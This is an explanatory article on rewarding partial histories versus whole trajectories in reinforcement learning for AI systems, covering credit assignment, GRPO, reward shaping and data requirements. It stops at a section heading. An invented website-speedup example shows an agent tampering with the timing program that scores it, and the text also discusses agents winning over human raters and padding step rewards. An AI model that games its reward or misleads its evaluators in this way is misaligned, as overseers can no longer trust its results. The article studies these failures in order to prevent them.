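# Rewarding partial histories or whole trajectories: how the timing of evaluation shapes what an AI system learns to do

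## What is rewarded, when it is judged and how far credit travels

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a conversation or a software project. A person or a program scores what the agent did, and a training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that behaviour with high scores becomes more frequent. These scores are called rewards. The designer can score the work in pieces, after each move or each line of reasoning, or score it once, when the task is over. This choice affects how fast the agent learns, how much feedback it needs and which kinds of cheating earn high rewards.

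For many tasks nobody can write the score as a formula, so learning from human feedback fits the score to people's judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent at work and asked which was better. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers, and the agent trained on the reward model's predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, which made it feasible to use human judgement in a method that can need thousands of hours of practice.

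### Histories, prefixes and episodes

Comparing the scoring of parts with the scoring of wholes takes a few exact terms, and Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, supply most of them. The agent takes an action, receives an observation from the environment, takes another action, and so on. A history is the record of this up to some point. After $m$ steps it is

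$$h_m = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_m, o_m),$$

where each $a$ is an action and each $o$ the observation that followed it. An episode is one full run of the task, $n$ steps long. A history of length $n$ is a complete history, or trajectory. A history that stops earlier is a partial history, or prefix.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, usually a trained neural network. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history so far. The environment assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given the history and the latest action. Multiplying all these probabilities along an episode gives the probability of that complete history. Training can change only the policy's probabilities, so it can only make some complete histories more likely and others less likely.

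Whoever sets up the problem decides how much behaviour counts as one step. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, describes two usual choices. When a model works through a maths problem in a single response, each token (a word or a piece of one) counts as an action, and an episode on a hard competition problem can run past 30,000 tokens. When a model browses the web or repairs software, each turn counts as an action, the tool or web page returns an observation, and episodes run from ten turns to more than a hundred. Episodes are very short in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The model replies to a customer's prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes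 this as a bandit problem, in which the entire reply is one action with one reward.

A reply that is a complete history in that setting would be a single action in a longer conversation, so "part" and "whole" depend on where the designer sets the episode's boundaries. Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* that each step a system prints out is the result of hidden computation. If the system thinks for five hours and then proposes to send one email, all of that thinking is part of one step.

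### Interchangeable on paper

A step reward is a reward for a prefix, or for the step that extends it. An outcome reward is a single reward for the complete history or its final result. The return is the total reward of an episode:

$$G(h_n) = r(h_1) + \gamma\, r(h_2) + \gamma^2 r(h_3) + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r(h_n).$$

Here $h_i$ is the prefix made up of the first $i$ steps of $h_n$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is a plain sum of the rewards.

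A reward sometimes has to depend on the whole prefix, meaning the sequence of states so far, rather than on the current state alone. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. The current state of the ward may not show whether the patient took the last pill two hours ago or nine, so the reward has to depend on earlier states too. The paper defines rewards on prefixes and values a policy by the expected discounted sum of those rewards. A designer who prefers rewards that depend only on the current state can have them by adding the relevant memory to the state. For instance, rewarding only the agent's first visit to a goal requires one extra bit, which records whether the agent has been there before.

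When rewards are defined on prefixes, it is easy to convert between step rewards and outcome rewards. The sum of an episode's step rewards is one number for the complete history, which is an outcome reward. Conversely, any outcome reward $R$ can be turned into a step reward that is zero on every incomplete prefix and equal to $R(h_n)$ at the end (divided by $\gamma^{n-1}$ if there is discounting), so that the return is exactly $R$. Armstrong and colleagues rely on this in a footnote. Their reward functions take only complete histories as input, and they remark that other writers would call these return functions and that their results apply equally to rewards on all histories.

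An episode with step rewards of 2, 0 and 5 has the same undiscounted return as one with no reward until a final 7. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that moving reward around within episodes leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as long as every episode's total stays the same. An agent that learns perfectly and counts the whole return will therefore end up with the same best behaviour whether reward arrives step by step or all at the end. Reward shaping, which adds step rewards to speed up learning, has to meet conditions of its own to keep this property.

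This result holds only if the algorithm counts the whole return. If it credits an action only with the reward that comes directly after it, the first action gets 2 when the rewards are 2, 0, 5 and nothing when they are 0, 0, 7, even though both add up to 7. The result also leaves out the people or models who supply the rewards. A supervisor who scores three steps as they happen knows less than one who reads the finished work, and there is no particular reason to expect the three scores to add up to the one the same supervisor would have given at the end.

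### Three separate choices

In training, an agent has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase the quantity that the training algorithm maximises. The terms "step reward" and "outcome reward" conflate three decisions that shape these incentives.

The most visible decision is what the judge looks at. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* gives the standard terms for models that write out their reasoning. Outcome supervision provides feedback on the final result, and process supervision provides feedback on each step. Other methods judge something in between. *PAWS* (2026), a method for learning from preferences, uses fixed-length segments, on the grounds that people's preferences over long trajectories are hard to elicit reliably. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and their judges took three to five seconds on average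 to compare them. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that had asked people about whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human effort.

Evaluation time is the moment at which the judge gives the score, and it determines what the judge can know. In foresight feedback, the judge scores a step before its consequences are known, so the score rests on a prediction. In hindsight feedback, the judge scores the same step after seeing its real or simulated consequences. The research organisation Ought (2022) uses foresight in its account of supervising process, where the system imitates actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help with the evaluation. Ought prefers this approach because it works on long tasks where no outcome is available yet, and because it leaves no outcome measure for the system to game. Byrnes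 describes a scheme with stricter timing, in which auditors freeze the system when it proposes a step and score the proposal without carrying it out.

The last decision is the optimisation horizon: how many steps of later reward the training algorithm counts in favour of an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning the algorithm looks for the action at step $i$ that maximises the expected value of

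$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

up to the end of the episode, where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$. The discount factor works as a soft cut-off. A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon at $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so that $\gamma = 0.5$ corresponds to two steps and $\gamma = 0.938$ to about sixteen. Which horizon serves best varies with the task. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to collect 40 rewards scattered in two clusters. With tight clusters an effective horizon of about 16 steps did best, and with more widely scattered ones the best value rose to about 32.

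At $\gamma = 0$ everything after $r_i$ drops out, so each action is judged only by its own reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as having a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. Under the ordinary objective, an agent choosing an action has this incentive over the present state and reward and all later ones. Under the one-step objective, it has the incentive only over the present state and reward. That still includes the source of the present reward, so an agent trained this way can gain by making a human rater think well of a bad action.

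People who judge only short pieces of behaviour can still produce an agent with a long horizon. In the video-clip comparisons, people judged a second or two of behaviour at a time, the reward model turned their answers into a reward for every time step, and the agent trained to maximise the sum of those rewards.

### Careful, quick or tampering

A small invented example shows how the three choices interact. An agent has two steps to speed up a slow website. In the first step, it can trace the cause of the slowness (careful), shrink a few images (quick), or alter the program that will time the site at the end (tampering). A supervisor scores this step as soon as it is over. In the second step, the agent finishes the job and submits it, and the timing program then produces the final score.

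| First action | Score after step one | Final score | The two scores summed | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Tampering | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The supervisor gives careful work a 1, because a page of notes has not made anything faster yet. Quick work gets a 2 for a small visible gain. Tampering gets a 0, because the supervisor sees an edit to a file unrelated to the website and does not realise what it is for.

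If the designer trains on the final score alone and lets it count in full towards the first action, tampering earns the most, with 15 against 10 and 4 for the alternatives. This is reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step reward hacking when the high return requires at least two steps. Here, altering the timing program earns nothing in itself, and submitting the site earns 15 only because of the alteration.

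Now the designer adds the supervisor's score. The totals are 11, 6 and 15, so tampering still wins. The supervisor gave it the lowest score of the three, but this made no difference because the algorithm still credits the 15 to the earlier action that made it possible.

Giving the step scores more weight makes careful, the right action, win only within a narrow range. Multiplying them by a weight $k$ changes the totals to $k + 10$ for careful, $2k + 4$ for quick and 15 for tampering. Careful beats tampering once $k$ is above 5, but quick beats careful once $k$ is above 6. A designer who does not know the true values has no way of finding this range. Discounting has the same problem. Multiplying the final score by $\gamma$ ranks the actions just as multiplying the step scores by $1/\gamma$ does, so careful wins only for $\gamma$ between about 0.17 and 0.2.

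If the designer credits the first action with only its own score, the three options score 1, 2 and 0, and the agent learns to be quick. This removes the incentive to tamper, even though the supervisor still does not know that the edit was tampering. Farquhar and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments, with identical step rewards under both objectives. Quick work has a true value of 4, compared with 0 for tampering and 10 for careful work. The agent does not learn to be careful because the supervisor undervalued careful work and no later reward corrects the mistake.

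A better judge would correct this. If the supervisor could see where the notes were leading and scored careful work at 3, the comparison would be 3, 2 and 0, and the agent would learn to be careful. The supervisor only has to rank the options correctly, which is less demanding than predicting their final scores. But if the supervisor mistook the edit to the timing program for a clever improvement and gave it 4, tampering would score highest again, this time within a single step, and a short horizon would not prevent that.

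When the evaluation happens can also undo this arrangement. If the supervisor scores the first step only after the timing program has run, they see a reading of 15, conclude that the odd edit must have been a clever one, and score it highly. The algorithm still counts only one step of reward, but that reward now depends on the false reading.

I would not put weight on the particular numbers, but the structure is general.

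Adding step rewards does not by itself remove a long-range incentive, because the later reward still counts. Cutting the horizon removes the incentive, but what the system learns then depends on how well the judge can predict which steps are worth taking.

The example also assumes that training finds the highest-scoring action however late the reward arrives. Real training has to work out which earlier actions deserve a later reward, a problem called credit assignment. The first questions are therefore how credit reaches those actions and how much data training needs when the only feedback is a single final verdict. Next come the results from models trained to reason with step labels or final-answer labels, and the ways models exploit rewards for intermediate steps. All of these topics treat the standard of judgement as fixed. The tampering action already strains this assumption, and an agent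 may also be able to influence which reward function applies to it, or what the person judging it prefers. Those possibilities change the value of foresight and hindsight feedback, and therefore the case for training on one step at a time.

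## How credit reaches earlier steps, and when step rewards leave the goal unchanged

Suppose a language model writes twenty lines of algebra and a program checks only the answer on the last one. The training algorithm has to turn the result, a 1 or a 0, into an adjustment for all twenty lines. The crudest method gives every line the same credit, so all twenty become more likely after a right answer and less likely after a wrong one. In any single answer, this can credit the wrong lines, since a right answer can contain a blunder that the model later repaired, and a wrong one can contain nineteen sound lines. The method works over many attempts because sound lines turn up more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

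### The same credit for every token

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, uses this crude method. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and a program or a reward model gives each answer a reward $R_i$. Every token in answer $i$ then gets the credit

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

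Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token in a correct answer gets a credit of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and every token in a wrong answer gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. As *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) points out, every token in an answer gets the same credit. A mistake that the model later corrected therefore gets the same +1.73 as the correction, and nineteen correct lines before a mistake get the same -0.58 as the mistake.

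The size of the credit depends on how often the model answers the question correctly. If only one answer in eight is correct, each of its tokens gets +2.65 and each token in the other answers gets -0.38. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, no answer differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people often run GRPO with far more samples per question than they use with other methods, because an answer's credit depends entirely on how it compares with the rest of its group.

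Uniform credit still works on average. Suppose half the answers open with a method that leads to a correct result 40% of the time, and half open with one that does so 10% of the time, so 25% are correct overall. In a large group, the better opening earns an average credit of $(0.40-0.25)/0.433 = +0.35$ and the worse one earns -0.35, which are the right signs. But 60% of the answers with the better opening are still wrong, and the opening gets -0.58 in each of those, so the model needs many samples to learn reliably which opening is better.

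Later steps add another source of noise, because GRPO compares each answer with the average for the question and ignores how likely the model already was to succeed when it took the step. Once the model has found the key idea in a problem, nearly everything it writes next earns positive credit, including pointless digressions. Credit that falls equally on every possible next token cancels out over many samples, because the probabilities of those tokens add up to 1, but it may not cancel out over a small number of samples.

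A token's weight can also depend on the length of its answer. The original GRPO first averages over the tokens within each answer, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as a token in a 100-token answer. Most libraries now weight all tokens in the group equally, which *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes as fairer credit assignment, especially for long reasoning. Neither version distinguishes good tokens from bad ones within an answer.

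GRPO can make that separation if someone supplies step rewards. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a variant that normalises the step rewards across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards that come after it. If an answer's three steps end with normalised rewards of +1, -0.5 and +0.3, tokens in the first step get +0.8, tokens in the second get -0.2 and tokens in the third get +0.3. The bad second step no longer lowers the credit for the third, though it still lowers the credit for the first.

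### Estimating the value of a prefix

Without step rewards, the algorithm can still assign credit to each step by comparing the value of the work before and after it. The value of a prefix $h$ under a policy $\mu$, written $V^\mu(h)$, is the average final reward when $\mu$ continues from $h$ to the end. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the value is the chance of success. A step that raises this chance from 0.4 to 0.7 gets a credit of 0.3, even if a later mistake makes the final answer wrong.

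Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies, trains a second neural network, the critic, to predict these values. *VinePPO* (2024) found that, on mathematical reasoning, such critics often inaccurately estimated the value of a prefix and ranked candidate next steps barely better than chance. These errors could explain why methods that give every token the same credit do about as well as PPO.

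*VinePPO* replaces the critic with fresh rollouts. The algorithm stops at a prefix, has the model finish the answer $K$ times from there, and averages the final rewards:

$$V(h) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{(k)}.$$

With these estimates, the method consistently outperformed PPO and methods without step-level credit on several mathematical tasks. It depends on restarting an episode from the middle, which is easy when the prefix is text but much harder when a robot is halfway through folding a shirt. Zhang notes that even with text, feeding the prefix back into the model may not reproduce the exact internal state of the original run.

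Rollouts also take a lot of compute. With ten continuations from each prefix, the estimated difference between prefixes with true values of 0.4 and 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.21, so a real gain of 0.3 can easily come out near zero. A hundred continuations per prefix reduce the error to about 0.07, but a twenty-step answer then needs around 2,000 extra continuations.

The choice between critics and rollouts is not settled. *TPPO* (2026) returns to the critic and changes how the critic learns, to avoid both extra step labels and extra rollouts. It also describes two other recent fixes, one that trains the critic by classification and one that drops token-level credit and treats the entire chain of reasoning as a single action.

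### Paying an agent to go in circles

All these methods leave the reward at the end and try to distribute the credit better. A designer can instead add rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping, but these can change what the agent learns to do.

In a classic example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, since it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

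Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe another way the same task can go wrong. Bonuses for staying balanced can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. If turning towards the goal also risks a fall, the best policy may be to circle forever.

The same thing happens with a bonus for reaching a checkpoint. Suppose an agent has 40 steps, a goal that gives 10 and ends the episode, and a checkpoint that gives 1 for each arrival. The checkpoint is one step from the start, and the goal is one step beyond it. Going straight to the goal earns 11. Stepping on and off the checkpoint for all 40 steps earns 20. The best plan is to step on and off until one step remains and then move to the goal, which earns 30.

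Rewarding only the first visit stops the circling, but the bonus still adds 1 to every route through the checkpoint. The agent will therefore reject a shortcut that avoids the checkpoint, even if the shortcut is worth up to 1 more before the bonus is counted.

### Paying for a change in potential

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of step reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state a number, its potential $\Phi$, which says roughly how promising the state is. A prefix can play the role of the state, since it contains everything that has happened so far. The extra reward for step $i$ is the discounted potential of the new prefix minus the potential of the old one:

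$$F_i = \gamma\,\Phi(h_i) - \Phi(h_{i-1}),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting point, before any action. Over an episode of three steps the extra rewards add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(h_1)-\Phi(h_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(h_2)-\Phi(h_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(h_3)-\Phi(h_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(h_3)-\Phi(h_0).$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes. For an episode of $n$ steps, the shaped return is

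$$G'(h_n) = G(h_n) + \gamma^n\Phi(h_n) - \Phi(h_0).$$

The agent cannot affect $\Phi(h_0)$, because it has not acted yet. If the potential at the end of every episode is zero, shaping lowers the return of every complete history from that starting point by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same.

In the checkpoint example, let the checkpoint have a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0, with no discounting. The agent gains 1 for arriving at the checkpoint and loses 1 for leaving, so a loop adds no net reward. Every route that reaches the goal receives a total of 10, as it did before the designer added anything. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares potential shaping to conservative vector fields in physics. Gravity is such a field, so carrying a weight up a hill and back to its starting height takes no net work against gravity.

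The original proof works one decision at a time, which means it also covers tasks that never end. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the next reward $r$ and the best return from the next state $s'$:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets:

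$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$, so the differences between the actions' values don't change.

The derivation also shows that a good potential is close to the best achievable value of each state. If $\Phi$ equaled that value, the best action would always be worth 0 after shaping and every worse action would be worth less, so the agent could tell them apart without waiting for the end of the episode. Nobody knows the true values in advance, so designers approximate them. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossing a grid received a reward of −1 per step, and 80% of its attempted moves went in the chosen direction. Ng and colleagues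 used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential.

A potential, then, works like a hint about the values. The course notes *Reward Shaping* cite a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora showing that an agent can get the same advantages without any extra reward if its value estimates start at $\Phi$.

The guarantee also preserves any mistake in the final reward. If the designer in the website example uses the supervisor's scores as potentials, the agent gains them after the first step and loses them after the second. The total then depends only on the timing program's scores, so tampering still earns the most reward. A designer who wants the supervisor's judgement to overrule the timing program needs a step reward that changes the best policy.

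### Endings, and other safe rewards

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the condition on endings matters, using an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent chooses between them from a state with a potential of 0. After shaping, the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above $10/99$, or about 0.1.

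Setting the potential of every final state to zero fixes the problem, because the shaping reward on the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last transition, which does not fix the problem because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier, between the states that lead to the two endings.

A final state here is any state in which an episode stops, including when the agent runs out of time. If a language model hits its length limit halfway through a promising proof, the last step has to cancel the potential of that partial proof. Otherwise the model can earn reward for having a proof that looks promising when it is cut off. The same partial proof keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

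Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions, a potential difference is the only extra reward guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. *Reward Shaping* notes that their proof relies on an assumption about the range of possible environments, and that Jenner and colleagues reached a similar result from weaker assumptions.

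A designer who knows something about the environment has more freedom in choosing step rewards. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier to tell the steps of successful episodes from those of failed ones. Their agent gets the usual reward for success, plus a bonus for steps that look like past successes and a penalty for steps that look like past failures. This extra reward is not a potential difference, but they prove that any policy that maximises it also maximises success if the environment is deterministic and the method simply counts past visits. The proof relies on the fact that, in a deterministic environment, a step that once led to success can do so again. When outcomes are partly random, a step that worked once may usually fail.

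Real robots are not strictly deterministic, but the method still helped. Fine-tuning one large robot model converged about twice as fast, and in many cases robots learned tasks they failed to learn from the final reward alone.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning on robots have relied on simpler, direct shaping rewards that can change the best policy. Studies that found faster learning with potential-based rewards mostly used grid worlds or other small systems. An engineer who can watch the robot and rewrite the reward when it starts circling may have little need for a guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

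### Rewarding progress towards success

For a task with only a final reward, the value $V^\mu$ is a natural potential. Let $Q^\mu(h,a)$ be the average final reward after the agent takes action $a$ at prefix $h$ and then follows $\mu$. The advantage is

$$A^\mu(h,a) = Q^\mu(h,a) - V^\mu(h).$$

When a language model adds a line to its answer, the new prefix is the old one plus that line. $Q^\mu(h,a)$ is then the value of the new prefix, and with $\gamma = 1$ the advantage is the difference in potential between the new prefix and the old one. In an environment that responds unpredictably, the advantage is the average of that difference over the possible responses. On the last step, the actual result replaces the new prefix's value.

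Suppose each step earns the change in the chance of success. The chance starts at 0.4, rises to 0.7, falls to 0.6, and the last step then produces a correct answer, which brings it to 1. The steps earn +0.3, -0.1 and +0.4, which add up to 0.6. If the last step had produced a wrong answer, it would have earned -0.6 and the total would have been -0.4. Either way, the total is the final reward (1 or 0) minus the initial 0.4, which is a constant.

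Rewarding each step with the chance of success itself, rather than the change in that chance, can favor unnecessary steps. A model that spends three steps at a chance of 0.8 receives 2.4 in total, while one that solves the problem in a single step with a chance of 0.9 receives 0.9. If the reward is instead the change, and the starting chance is 0.5, the slower model receives 0.3, 0 and 0, and the direct one receives 0.4. Padding of this kind is one way language models exploit step rewards in practice.

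Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turned this contrast into a theorem. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_{A^\mu}(\pi)$ for its expected return when each step pays the advantage under $\mu$. Then

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

Since $J(\mu)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the policy that earns the most advantage also earns the most true reward. This holds for any reference policy $\mu$, including a poor one.

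$Q^\mu$ has no such guarantee, and Jia and colleagues show this with a task of two choices. The agent first goes to room B or room C, earning no reward for the move, and then makes a good or a bad choice there. In B, the good choice earns a reward of 1 and the bad one 0. In C, the good choice earns 2/3 and the bad one 1/2. The reference policy goes to B and would make the bad choice in either room.

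| Route | True reward | Sum of $Q^\mu$ | Sum of $A^\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then good | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, then bad | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, then good | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, then bad | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent that maximises the sum of $Q^\mu$ goes to C and gets 2/3, which is 1/3 less than the best route gives. The step into C earns 1/2 for the reward the reference policy would collect from there, and the next step then earns the actual reward in full. Subtracting $V^\mu$ removes this double counting. In this example the sums of advantages equal the true rewards, because the reference policy itself earns 0.

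Jia and colleagues say that using $Q$-functions as rewards is theoretically incorrect. Their counterexample proves that it can go wrong, but doesn't show how often it does when training language models.

The result also depends on the optimisation horizon. If the algorithm credits each action only with its own step reward, the agent also chooses C when rewarded with the advantage, because 1/2 is greater than 0. $Q^\mu$ and $A^\mu$ then always lead to the same choice, because they differ only by $V^\mu(h)$, which is the same for every action at $h$. The agent still improves on the reference policy, from 0 to 2/3. If the designer then recomputes the values with the improved policy as the new reference, B is worth 1 and C is worth 2/3, so the agent learns the best route in the next round of training.

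Although any reference policy $\mu$ can be used, not every choice speeds up learning. If $\mu$ fails from every prefix unless the last step happens to be right, its advantages are zero until that step, and the agent again learns from a single final reward. A policy that succeeds from almost every prefix is no more useful, because few steps change its chance of success.

In practice the designer has only an estimate of the advantage. Jia and colleagues bound the resulting loss, assuming that the learner knows how the environment responds to actions. If the estimate has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the data, the final policy falls short of the best by at most

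$$2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon_{\text{alg}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ is how far training falls short of the best policy for the estimated reward. The coverage measure $C$ is the largest factor by which some policy could take a given step more often than that step appears in the data. With 20 steps, a $C$ of 25 and an error of 0.01, the first term is 2, so the bound guarantees nothing, because the total reward is at most 1. With an error of 0.001, the first term is 0.2.

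A network that predicts advantages directly can make errors that add up around a loop, and training will find the loop if its total reward is positive. It is safer to learn a value estimate, reward each step by the change in that estimate, and use the true final reward at the end. These step rewards telescope even when the estimate is badly wrong, so under the full return its errors can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the shaping theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time, so the estimate can also change during training.

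## How much more data a single final verdict requires

A supervisor who scores every step of a twenty-step episode supplies twenty numbers, and one who scores only the result supplies one. Learning from results can take far more than twenty times as much data when an episode counts only if every step succeeds. With two options at each step, there are $2^{20}$ possible episodes, about a million, and each verdict describes only one of them. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 show that most of this extra data is unnecessary when the final score is a sum of contributions from the steps.

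### Working out step rewards from totals

Suppose an agent chooses A or B, then C or D, and its final score is the sum of a hidden reward for each choice. A followed by C scores 5, A followed by D scores 3, and B followed by C scores 4. Replacing C with D lowers the score by 2, so B followed by D must score 2, even if nobody has tried it. The totals don't determine whether A is worth 1 and C is worth 4, or A is worth 2 and C is worth 3, but the best choices are the same either way.

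Jia and colleagues, who also proved the result about advantages as step rewards, showed that this works in general. They start from a fixed dataset of $n$ trajectories, produced by some policy $\mu$ and labelled only with their totals. The learner splits the data in half. On one half it finds the reward function whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals, by least squares. It uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, then runs any algorithm that learns from step rewards. If $\hat r$ is the fitted reward function, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every policy $\pi$ satisfies

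$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}(\pi,\mu)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the return that the fitted rewards predict for $\pi$, $J(\pi)$ is the true expected return on a scale from 0 to 1, $H$ is the number of steps, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". For a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, the data needed grows at most like $H^3 C_{\text{step}}/\varepsilon^2$, where $C_{\text{step}}$ measures coverage. If coverage stays the same, doubling the number of steps multiplies this bound by eight.

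### Covering steps and covering whole episodes

Coverage measures how well the data represent what $\pi$ would do. For each step $h$, state $s$ and action $a$, divide the probability that $\pi$ reaches $s$ and takes $a$ by the same probability for $\mu$. The largest of these ratios is

$$C_{\text{step}}(\pi,\mu) = \max_{h,s,a}\frac{\Pr_\pi(s_h=s \text{ and } a_h=a)}{\Pr_\mu(s_h=s \text{ and } a_h=a)}.$$

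A value of 2 means that nothing $\pi$ does is more than twice as common under $\pi$ as under $\mu$. If $\pi$ does something that $\mu$ never does, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

The same ratio for complete trajectories, $C_{\text{traj}}$, can be much larger. Suppose $\mu$ chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of twenty steps, $\pi$ always takes the first action, and the state is the step number. At each step, $\pi$'s action appears in half the episodes, so $C_{\text{step}}$ is 2. Its complete sequence appears in about one in a million episodes, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{20}$.

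The obvious analysis of learning from totals depends on $C_{\text{traj}}$, because a good fit guarantees accurate totals only for the kinds of episodes in the data. For example, the fitted rewards might overrate step 3 by 0.3 and underrate step 8 by 0.3. These errors cancel in the data, but they might not cancel for a new policy that acts the same way at step 3 and differently at step 8.

Jia and colleagues rule this out using the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Among episodes that pass through the same state $s_h$, what happened earlier is then independent of what happens later. Let $f$ be the fitted reward minus the true reward, added up over part of an episode. Then

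$$\operatorname{Var}(f_{\text{total}}\mid s_h) = \operatorname{Var}(f_{\text{before}}\mid s_h) + \operatorname{Var}(f_{\text{after}}\mid s_h).$$

If the total error is small in nearly all these episodes, both terms on the right must be small. The error so far is therefore almost the same, roughly some value $c(s_h)$, however the episode reached $s_h$. The error on the next step is then roughly $c(s_{h+1}) - c(s_h)$, a difference in potential like those in reward shaping. These differences telescope to almost nothing over a complete episode. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and $\pi$ visits them at most $C_{\text{step}}$ times as often as $\mu$ did.

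In the original version of this argument, the mean squared error of the totals can grow by a factor of about $H^3 C_{\text{step}}$ when the policy changes. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simplified the proof and improved the bound, showing that the square of the average error under $\pi$ is at most $H C_{\text{step}}$ times the mean squared error in the data.

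In a language model, if each token is an action and the state is all the text so far, the last state contains the whole trajectory, so $C_{\text{step}}$ is essentially $C_{\text{traj}}$, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. If a policy makes each token of some 100-token answer only 1.1 times as likely as $\mu$ does, the ratio for the whole answer is already about 13,800. This weakens the guarantees for both final verdicts and step rewards, because standard bounds for step rewards contain the same coverage term, so it doesn't show that step labels would do better. Any success has to come from reward models that generalise across similar texts. Some less demanding definitions of coverage take such generalisation into account.

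### The extra factor of H

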